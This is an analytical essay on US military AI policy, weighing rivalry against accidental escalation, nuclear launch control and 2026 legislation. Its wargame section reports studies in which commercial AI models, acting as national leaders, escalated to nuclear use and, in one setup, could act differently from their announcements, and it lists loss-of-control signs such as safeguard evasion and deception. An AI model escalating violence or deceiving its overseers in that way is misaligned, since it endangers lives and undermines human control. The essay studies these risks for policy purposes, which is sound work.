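The risk of falling behind a rival and the risk of an accidental war often call for opposite remedies. For example, a missile defense that decides to fire in two seconds gives a country under attack an advantage over a rival whose crews need a minute, so a government worried about falling behind will want it. But if the radar mistakes an airliner for a missile, nobody has time to stop the shot, so a government worried about an accidental war will want a slower system.

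### From Japan to China

The first rival was an ally, Japan, whose government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers for AI. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who reviewed a history of DARPA's Strategic Computing program, wrote that fear of the Japanese project was used to lobby Congress for more research money. In 1984 the Lederberg task force, which had not been instructed to study that rivalry, called Japan's effort "closely related" to its own subject.

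DARPA had already argued in *Strategic Computing* (1983) that intelligent machines would let the United States hold off larger armies and so "diminish the likelihood of major conflict". On this view, getting ahead would address the risks from both rivalry and escalation. But DARPA also recorded that commanders worried about what autonomous systems would do in the transition from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly.

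Japan was a weaker rival in AI than Americans had feared, and neither country built the machine intelligence it had set out to build. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Japan's computer project had moved away from AI, although an American scientist who saw the machine thought the project was on track as computer research. DARPA spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

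In 2016 the Defense Science Board wrote that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, though it found this hard to quantify. With no single rival in mind, it said the Pentagon must take "immediate action" to exploit autonomy and to counter its use by others. Much of its evidence was commercial, such as Amazon's warehouse robots and software that spots a fraudulent card payment within 10 milliseconds. These examples showed that the technology was useful and that anyone could buy it, but they were weaker evidence that the Pentagon would lose a war if it adopted autonomy slowly.

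The board also wrote that "speed matters," both in fielding autonomy and in using it to decide faster than an enemy could react. One system it imagined would run a rapid exchange of cyber attacks and defenses by itself. The board presented fast decisions as a benefit, but they are also the main cause of the escalation that later advisers feared.

The NSCAI's *Final Report* warned in 2021 that within a decade the US military could lose its technical advantage and China could become the world leader in AI. It called for the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that troops would have basic digital skills and the software and networks to use AI throughout their training and operations. The NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* told senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk" in pursuing new technologies. In the introductory *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work defended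 acting early by quoting Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least.

### Both risks in one report

In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners also warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons around the world could cause "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". They wrote that a race between countries could produce this result, because countries would feel pressure to field untested systems and would prefer designs that react faster and leave people less time to oversee them.

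The commissioners gave that warning in a passage about Russia and China, whose procedures they considered weaker than American ones. But the pressure they described affects every country in the race, including the United States, whose leaders have just been told to accept more risk. Better procedures would help the United States resist that pressure only if officials were willing to miss a deadline to follow them.

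Where the two risks call for different policies, the report's recommendations respond mainly to rivalry. Rivalry is the reason for the 2025 deadline, the proposed $40 billion for research and the whole second half of the report, titled "Winning the Technology Competition". The report covers escalation in part of one chapter and proposes no budget for it. That chapter has no separate action plan, as other chapters do, but the commissioners explained that they had put the actions in the chapter itself because the topic was so important.

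Congress shaped how the commission balanced military advantage against the risk of escalation. In the commission's founding law, it asked how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI, as Klare (2021) pointed out in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. The law also listed "escalation dynamics" among the subjects to consider, as The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* noted, so the commissioners had authority to weigh one against the other. The Future of Life Institute (2020) and its two co-signers had asked them to weigh military advantage against the dangers of arms races, accidents and escalation. The commissioners never stated how much advantage they would give up to make an accidental war less likely.

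### Four premises for speed

Neither the Defense Science Board nor the NSCAI set out its case for speed as a formal argument, but between them they relied on four premises:

1. AI gives a decisive military edge.
2. Rivals will not hold back.
3. Delay costs more than error.
4. Engineers can fix faults after fielding.

The advisers themselves supplied the best objection to the first premise. The board wrote that autonomy was readily available to allies and adversaries, and Schmidt and Work described AI as often open-source and spreading fast. An advantage that a rival can copy within a year matters little unless war happens in that year. Supporters can reply that software spreads much faster than the ability to use it. An army has to retrain its staff, organize its data and rewrite its plans, which is why the NSCAI set a goal for readiness rather than for inventions. This is a good reply, but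 it implies that the race takes years, so a few extra months of testing for one weapon would rarely lose it.

The second premise may be wrong, because officials can misjudge a rival, as they did with Japan's project. Stating it can also make it true, since Chinese planners read American reports and may conclude that the United States will not hold back either. Still, no government can see inside another's software, so none can safely count on a rival's restraint, even where it exists. That justifies keeping up with a rival but not copying its recklessness, because some precautions help whatever the other side does. A country that keeps software from launching its nuclear missiles, for example, is safer from its own errors even if its enemy takes no such care.

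Whether delay costs more than error depends on how much damage a failure of the system could do. Suppose a year of extra testing costs $100 million in lost usefulness and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If the system orders spare parts and a serious failure would cost $1 billion, the testing saves an average of $15 million (0.015 × $1 billion), which is less than the delay costs, so the Pentagon should field the system now. If the system could start a war that costs $1 trillion, the testing saves an average of $15 billion, and the Pentagon should wait.

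Supporters of speed can answer that delay may be catastrophic too. If going without the second system for a year raises the chance of losing an equally costly war by two percentage points, the delay costs another $20 billion, and fielding the system now is the right choice. This reasoning is valid, but it requires an estimate of that increase for each system. The board had conceded that it could not easily quantify the benefits, and a department-wide deadline applies equally to both systems.

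DARPA's 1983 plan contains a counterexample to the fourth premise. In a recent conflict, a computer-controlled radar faced an enemy who owned the same model. The enemy's aircraft approached in groups of four and then split up in four directions, and the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all. The solution was logically simple, but even in a crash program, programmers took several days to recreate the problem at home, write new software and fly it to the front.

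Engineers can now send out an update in hours, and the 2016 board argued that some faults appear only in use, so more time in the laboratory would not find them. This is a strong case for fielding most military software quickly, including software for logistics, maintenance and much intelligence work. The case is weak for systems that can open fire in a crisis, because a fault could start a war, and even a fast repair would then come too late.

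### Two defenses that react to each other

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more violent without any leader deciding that it should. The NSCAI said AI could cause this if a system fails, if two sides' systems interact in untested ways, or if a person or machine misreads a signal. Automation also leaves leaders less time to calm a conflict, as in the "flash war" that the Defense Innovation Board feared.

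Suppose two countries on either side of a narrow strait each have an automated defense that detects drones launched by the other and launches one and a half times as many in response. The first country's radar misidentifies a flock of birds as ten drones, and its system launches 15. The second country's system detects 15 real drones and launches about 23. The first then launches 34, and the second launches 51. If each response takes five seconds, the tenth comes 50 seconds after the error and involves more than 570 drones.

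Apart from the birds, nothing has gone wrong. Both systems are following their specifications, and neither president has ordered anything. The first country's testers could not have found the problem without the second country's software. If a duty officer takes two minutes to understand the situation, a battle will already be under way by then.

If the first country responds with a times as many drones as it sees, and the second with b times as many, each round of two responses multiplies the number of drones by a × b. In the example, that is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, so the exchange grows. If the product is below 1, the exchange dies out. The first country could achieve this alone by responding with half as many drones as it sees, since 0.5 × 1.5 is 0.75, but it would then also meet a real attack with half as many drones as the attacker.

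Rivalry worsens the risk of escalation. Fear of a rival pushes each country to raise its multiple, and each increase makes a false alarm more dangerous for both. Real systems would follow more complicated rules and eventually run out of drones, but any two defenses that each answer force with greater force have the same weakness.

### Tripwires and talks

The NSCAI suggested that the United States, Russia and China could agree to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would block certain steps until a person approved them. If the first country's system could not launch more than 30 drones without a human order, it would launch 15 in response to the birds, detect 23 launched in return, and then, ten seconds into the exchange, stop and wait for a human order before launching 34.

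A tripwire works even if only one side has it, as long as the other side's system reacts to new launches and not to drones already in the air. But in a real attack by 200 drones, it would halt the defense when it was most needed, as any military circuit breaker would. An agreement between the two sides would make that risk easier to accept, because each would expect fewer surprises from the other. To make the agreement verifiable, the commissioners suggested tamper-proof records that inspectors could check after a suspicious event.

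Most of these ideas came from outside the commission. Arms control experts met its representatives on November 24, 2020, and urged them to recommend tripwires, human control over nuclear decisions, and talks with Russia and China. Klare wrote that the commission adopted all of these in some form. His article appeared in the journal of the Arms Control Association, which had organized the meeting, but the commission's text supports his claim.

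The commissioners wanted to add AI to an existing US-Russian dialogue on strategic security and to start an equivalent one with China, which had resisted such talks for nearly a decade. The three countries could discuss where a conventional war might suddenly escalate. Later they might negotiate rules for autonomous craft, modeled on a 1972 agreement in which the US and Soviet navies promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. The United States suspended its dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but American and Chinese officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

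### Wargames and simulations

Nobody can test two countries' real defenses against each other, so the evidence comes from wargames. In late 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much work for the Pentagon, ran wargames with AI-driven forces. The speed of the unmanned systems occasionally led to escalation that the players had not intended, according to Security Management's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. This supports the theory that machine speed can cause unintended escalation, but "occasionally" does not specify how often it happened, and the players and designers already knew the theory.

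Newer studies let AI models make the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three commercial models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent action and told only that side that it was an accident.

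At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The table shows how often each model went further. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten a whole country.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
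| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident turned an already extreme choice into the most extreme one. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, Payne gave deadlines only to certain scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the scenario's. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

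*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises. They varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

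The studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once. A model with a 2 percent chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 28 percent of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length. Payne's figures are still two to three times higher than that. His models faced an opponent who kept responding, which fits the idea that escalation comes from interaction. They also played a game that somebody had to win, which may have discouraged concessions.

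Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were often inconsistent, which may matter more for the Pentagon than their more dramatic finding. The five answers to a crisis prompt all agreed in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try might give the opposite advice. The models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

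The researchers had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Payne cites an earlier US-China wargame in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but that game used older models. Neither 2026 study tested escalation at machine speed. Their models had as long as they needed to reason, and they showed poor or unstable judgment. The evidence for the strait scenario is still mostly RAND's game and reasoning about how the feedback would work.

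### Human control of nuclear launch

The NSCAI's firmest recommendation on escalation was that the United States should publicly affirm that only people can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and should press Russia and China to do the same. The commissioners thought this would reduce rivals' fear of a surprise attack by an American machine. They mentioned reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand", a system to authorize a nuclear launch automatically.

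The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify promises not to automate launch decisions, but argued that the promises would help anyway because the situation was "a classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, however, each side gains by cheating even when the other keeps its word, so a promise that nobody can check does little. The situation they described is what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which reassurance can work because each country would rather not automate its launch decisions as long as it believes that others have not. A leader who trusts machines more than people to carry out a launch order might automate regardless of what others promised, an exception the commissioners noted.

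The commission largely got its pledge, but the wording changed along the way.

| Date | Text | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Policy that a later administration can change |
| July 2024 | Senate amendment | The same | Not enacted |
| November 2024 | Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
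| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | Law, but only a statement of policy |

Biden and Xi made their statement at a meeting in Lima. They did not define human control or set up a way to verify it, but China had until then avoided such a commitment with the United States. According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear power except Israel and North Korea has now made such a commitment in some form.

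In July 2024 Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed an amendment to turn the Pentagon's wording into law. It would have required a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear weapons (Congressional Record, 2024). Congress chose a narrower text that left out "informing". Section 1638 of the FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act says AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Biden signed the act on December 23, the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion* reported.

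The provision was the first US legislation on AI in nuclear command, but the Pentagon had adopted a broader policy two years earlier. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, wrongly celebrates it as the first US policy on the subject. The new law is also weaker than section 224, the 1987 rule on missile defense, because it states a principle without backing it with a ban on funding. Senators proposed another nuclear provision in 2026.

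There is a reasonable case for leaving out "informing", because a strict rule might have blocked tools that make nuclear war less likely. The NSCAI itself wanted AI to help with early warning, where software that compares several sensors could expose a false alarm that one sensor would miss. But Congress could have allowed such tools and still required a person to check the original sensor data before anyone reported an attack to the president.

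A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. After detection, checks and briefings, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. If one AI system reported an attack and another drafted the list of responses, the president would choose a response and give the order, and officers would carry it out. People would have taken every step that section 1638 explicitly reserves for them, even if the reported attack was a software error.

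## What current US policy keeps, and why some concerns fell away

Since January 2026 the White House and the Pentagon have issued several orders to adopt military AI faster. The 2012 rules on human judgment, revised in 2023, still apply to autonomous weapons, and senators have tried to write stricter rules into law.

### Orders to move faster

Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the whole department on January 9. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), quotes two lines from it, "speed wins" and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a system's behavior matches what people want from it. The Defense Science Board and the NSCAI had also assumed that delay does more harm than error, and Hegseth made that assumption a general rule.

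The strategy omits the five ethical principles of 2020 but does not repeal them, and a law passed weeks earlier probably keeps them in effect. That law, the defense act for fiscal 2026, requires a Pentagon team to devise a standard way to assess AI models, including their "compliance with ethical principles". The method is not due until June 2027, and the team has until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, "major" means at least 500 users a year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. A targeting program that 40 officers use could therefore go unassessed.

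The strategy also calls for "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. A company that accepts it cannot use its terms of service to forbid something the law allows. A good argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a software vendor. But it makes gaps in the law more important. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress, and every such contract might then allow uses that today's version forbids. The directive featured prominently in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms in February.

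In a June 5 memorandum, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its buying procedures so that it can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. It also gave Hegseth until September 3, 90 days, to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and required him to review it every year. It is unclear whether he has updated it. Members of Congress may know more than the public, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief them within 30 days of any change to the directive.

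The largest new institution is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30 and which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The schedule comes from a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to name a commander by January 7 and have the command working at a basic level by October 1, 2027. The published deadlines cover robotics careers, legal powers and the commander's nomination, but not testing. Congress has to authorize a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress passes no law.

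### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act on June 10. In it, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but the draft would also write limits on them into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and end its attack. Weapons would need fail-safes for taking manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

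The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban is much stronger than section 1638 of the 2024 law, which only states a principle. The draft would not stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban.

Most of the committee's language came from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Critics had long complained that nobody had defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill defines them as two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Because the levels describe risk rather than human judgment, a reviewer who puts a swarm of radar-hunting drones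 at Level 2 still does not know what its commander has to decide.

The Coons-Reed bill would also reduce the number of officials who must approve an autonomous weapon. The directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each of two stages. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify it at both stages, and would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. This would save time, but the under secretary for policy, whose staff are the most likely to ask how another country might react to a weapon, would have no required role in the review.

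Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", which might include a retrained model even though its rare failures could be different. Other clauses would reduce this risk by calling for new tests after changes to a system, monitoring of changes in its data and surroundings, and analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The call for that analysis comes closer than the 2020 principles to addressing behavior that nobody thought to specify. The bill also has a long list of exceptions, including mines, unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems". The last exception might apply to the program that proposes 80 targets for an officer to approve, although the bill's stated scope includes AI that supports weapons.

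The rules on supervision, termination and fail-safes appear to come from Senator Mark Kelly's bill. As introduced in the US Congress, the bill applies them only "to the maximum extent practicable". An engineer could argue that a link for recalling a drone is impracticable where the enemy jams radio signals, even though commanders would most want one there.

The committee reported its draft to the full Senate on June 15. Democrats blocked it on July 14 over the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, not over anything it said about AI (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,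 2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's draft. A November summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*, still refers to the act by the committee's bill number. The full Senate has therefore probably not passed the text, and none of it is law.

The House would require less than the Senate committee. An early version of its bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee also includes a program for reporting AI incidents, so both chambers have some support for keeping incident records. Negotiators could drop or weaken anything that only the Senate committee wants.

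### Empty posts and a smaller testing office

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI assigned 64 tasks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on October 14 that 29 were still unfinished in April 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, wrote that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

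The Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported. The Senate committee's text would make the same office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work "against adaptive adversaries" and rarely fail. Congress could reject the cut, but if it agrees and the office's capacity falls in line with its budget, the office could closely follow only a third as many AI systems as it can now, while the new law would give it more to follow.

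The numbers may overstate the problem, because the military services and contractors do much of the testing themselves. Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. On that view, a separate office for responsibility matters less than good testers in every program. This is sensible, but it makes the proposed cut to the testing office more worrying than the seven empty posts.

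The people who want the weapons may also do some of the testing. A Senate staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the committee's bill would give a new drone command "some test and evaluation authorities". The command would know better than a distant office how its drones behave in the field, but its testers would work for a commander under pressure to deploy the drones by a deadline.

### Which concerns survived

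A policy can mention a concern without changing what anybody does. The table therefore rates whether each concern is in a text that officials must obey, whether someone in particular must act on it, and whether those people have staff and money. It covers the rules in force in early December 2026, so it leaves out the Senate's text. The scores are judgments, and some of the evidence on staff is limited.

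| Concern | In binding text? | Must someone act? | Staff and money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some systems cannot be tested well enough to build | Only by implication, in the review of weapons | Nobody has to identify such systems | None known |
| Systems that learn need continuous testing | Partly: autonomous weapons and widely used models | Yes: testers and the model assessment team | Weak, with a large cut proposed |
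| People should decide on the use of force | Yes: the directive, and section 224 for some missile defenses | Yes: three senior officials at each stage | Probably, but the reviews are not public |
| Operators should rely on a system only as far as it performs | Partly: clear displays and training for autonomous weapons | Nobody has to measure reliance | None known |
| People should be able to stop a system | Yes for autonomous weapons, weakly for other AI | Yes for those weapons | Three of ten responsible-AI posts filled |
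| People may lose control of very capable AI | Partly: the law orders a policy but sets no limits | Yes: the AI futures steering committee | No dedicated staff or budget |
| A rival may get ahead | Yes: the January strategy and the June order | Yes: most of the department | Yes |
| Automated systems may escalate a conflict | No general rule | Nobody | None known |
| Only people should launch nuclear weapons | Partly: a statement of policy, without a ban | No new duty | Existing nuclear command staff |

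Fear of a rival is the only concern that clearly passes all three tests. Human authority over the use of force comes second. Most of the others are weakest on money and staff.

Loss of control has a stronger place in written policy than its treatment by JASON and the NSCAI would suggest, because Congress has ordered senior officials to plan for it. But the steering committee only has to meet once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet three or four times before its report is due in January 2027, and they expect its busy members to be tempted to delegate the work. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing on the plans. A bill on Gillibrand's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) is more specific. It covers model behaviors that the Pentagon did not already know about, including "evasion of safeguards", "deceptive behavior" and "unauthorized autonomous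 action". These are likely to be the first signs people would see if they were losing control of a system.

If the Senate committee's text became law, the first-column entries for stopping a weapon and for nuclear launch would improve, but the rows on escalation and on systems that nobody should build would hardly change.

### When advisers deserve credit

The survival of a concern does not prove that advisers kept it alive. Officials may have thought of a rule first, or they and the advisers may have taken it from somebody else. A claim of influence is convincing if it meets four conditions:

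- Someone involved in making the policy names the advisers as its source. Credit from the advisers themselves counts for less.
- The policy repeats distinctive wording or an unusual idea from the advice.
- The advice came first, early enough for policymakers to use it.
- Nobody else is a likelier source.

The NSCAI has a strong but uneven claim to have shaped the defense act for fiscal 2021. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, said lawmakers put 19 of its recommendations into the act, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). Rigler was not a neutral source, but the timing is consistent with her account. The commission published recommendations throughout 2020 while Congress was writing the act, which became law on January 1, 2021. Legislators had also created the commission and chosen most of its members, so they were likely to listen to it.

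One of the 19 was to evaluate recruits' ability in computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps that a computer could follow. Few other groups were asking the military for that, so the commission is the most likely source. Another was more money for AI research outside defense. Universities, companies and the White House had wanted this for years, so Congress might well have provided it without the commission. The Batch also reports that the commission's recommendations entered more than 190 laws in 2021. Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year, so the figure may count individual provisions instead.

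The examples from the act are about staff and research, and the example closest to risk came from outside it. Rigler credited the commission with the State Department's decision in January 2021 to form a cyberspace bureau, whose tasks included making AI-driven conflict less likely. But the department had told Congress of its plan for such a bureau in June 2019, before the commission had recommended anything. The commission could not have originated the plan, though it may have helped to revive it after it stalled. On this evidence, the commission had more effect on the Pentagon's ability to use AI than on the limits the Pentagon places on it.

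The Defense Innovation Board's influence on the Coons-Reed bill is harder to judge. The bill gives the Pentagon five duties that match the five principles of 2020 in the same order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. People must remain responsible, officials must take "deliberate steps", staff must have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, testing must continue throughout a system's life, and operators must be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves.

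But the bill more likely drew on the Pentagon's version of the principles than on the board's, because it mostly follows the Pentagon's wording where the two differ. For instance, it mentions "unintended consequences", where the board had written "unintended harm or disruption". Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly reported that Kelly's measure, which the committee also adopted, puts a 2023 Pentagon policy into law. The board deserves indirect credit because it wrote the text that the Pentagon adapted, and Coons and Reed seem to have used the Pentagon's version.

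The bill makes one important change to the Pentagon's wording by requiring "a means for human intervention" to stop a system. This is close to what Danny Hillis asked the board for in 2019, but there is no sign that the senators were following his advice. They had more recent reasons to want the requirement. By June 2026 the United States was rapidly increasing its use of AI in its war with Iran, and the dispute with Anthropic had made the rules on autonomous weapons a public issue.

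### Why other concerns fell away

The concerns in the table that current policy retains least are that some systems should not be built, that machines may escalate a conflict, and that trust in a system should match its performance. The idea that people should be able to stop every AI system, not only weapons, has also lost much of its support. No single reason explains all four changes.

Sponsors choose the questions panels study. That explains well why the Defense Science Board warned of too much trust in 2005 and too little in 2012, although the two task forces also had different members. It does not explain the treatment of escalation and loss of control well, because sponsors asked about both. Congress explicitly told the NSCAI to consider escalation, and one of the Pentagon's four questions to JASON was about loss of control. Panels can also go beyond their question. Nobody asked the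 1984 task force whether DARPA was promising too much, but it printed two letters from members who thought so.

Business interests may help explain why the NSCAI attached so much money to competition and so little to escalation, but they do not explain which dangers the advisers saw. Executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle sat on the commission, and their companies stood to gain if the Pentagon bought AI faster. If such interests had decided which dangers advisers saw, JASON's university scientists should have worried most about losing control of AI, and boards full of technology executives least. Instead, JASON dismissed that fear, while the Defense Innovation Board debated off switches and the NSCAI warned of accidental war. Many professors depend on research grants, so they have interests too, but more fear of AI would probably have brought JASON's colleagues more grants.

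The loss of the oldest concern has more to do with the remedy it required. If Parnas was right about missile defense, the only remedy was not to build it, and a program manager cannot do that without ending the program. The Brooks task force of 1987 and later panels instead recommended steps officials could take, from better management to new test ranges. Each recommendation was reasonable, but together they left little room for concluding that a system should not be built.

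Human authority over force has lasted better than any other limit on AI, even though it is now largely a management task of forms, reviews and signatures. Its advantage is that a weapon cannot go ahead until officials have signed. Most programs could go ahead whether or not the 64 tasks in the responsible AI plan were done, so work on those tasks could lapse for months without anyone deciding to abandon it.

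Changes in technology made some concerns obsolete. Engineers no longer pay $1,000 for each rule in an expert system, or look for specialists in a kind of war that nobody has fought. But the objection to relying on a system that nobody can test realistically applies at least as well to neural networks, and Golden Dome has revived the plan that originally raised it, a nationwide missile defense.

Rebecca Slayton, a historian of science and technology at Cornell University, gives a subtler explanation in *Arguments that Count* (2013), which compares how physicists and computer scientists argued about missile defense from 1949 on. Physicists could calculate a radar's range or the speed an interceptor needed, so the government's science advisers concentrated on those problems. The advisers knew from the 1950s that a defense would need very fast computers, but they had no authoritative way to analyze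 what might go wrong with the software until decades later, when computing had become a science of its own. Slayton calls the knowledge and mathematical rules that let experts make such arguments a "disciplinary repertoire".

Her idea fits much of the later record. Testers can calculate how many failure-free trials they need, and policy still includes continuous testing. Nobody has an agreed way to calculate the chance that two countries' drones will trigger each other, or to measure whether an officer trusts a program too much, so these dangers are harder to turn into a requirement than to mention in a report.

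Slayton explains how advisers come to see a risk better than she explains why the government later stops attending to it. The standard of "appropriate" human judgment has lasted since 2012 although nobody can measure it, perhaps because military lawyers have their own repertoire for deciding who is responsible. Computing was an established discipline by 1985, and Parnas made an argument that other computer scientists could follow and test. Congress's own technical advisers largely accepted that argument in 1988, but it still faded.

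Some concerns may seem to have disappeared only because discussion of them is secret. The public can read only an executive summary of most Defense Science Board studies since 2020. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Pentagon officials were "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through the senior review. Since 2025, however, the law has required an annual report to Congress on approvals and deployments. Secrecy is most likely to hide concerns about escalation, because a serious study of it would describe how American weapons respond to an attack. Yet the Pentagon removed the word "escalatory" from its principles in a public document, and Hegseth's strategy, which omits the principles, is also public. Engineers who build ordinary military software would also be unlikely to see a secret study, so it could do little to change their designs.

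Changed political priorities explain much of what happened in 2026. The January strategy put speed first, and the budget request would shrink the testing office. Even the Coons-Reed bill, which keeps much of the 2020 principles, calls for deliberate steps to ensure "accuracy" where the Pentagon had promised to minimize unintended bias. But several losses came before the present administration took office. The Pentagon dropped the word "escalatory" in February 2020, and the responsible AI council stopped meeting in late 2024.

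The change in priorities is mainly in the White House and the Pentagon, while Congress has been moving in the opposite direction. The committee's Republican majority accepted Coons and Reed's text into its draft. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees efforts in both chambers' bills to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

The concern about escalation is the hardest omission to explain, since both Congress and the NSCAI took it seriously. It probably fell away because no single program causes escalation. In the example of the two drone defenses, a reviewer who examined either system alone would have found no reason to reject it. To catch the risk, someone would have to be responsible for how American systems behave together and against a rival's, and none of the 2026 orders gives anyone that job.
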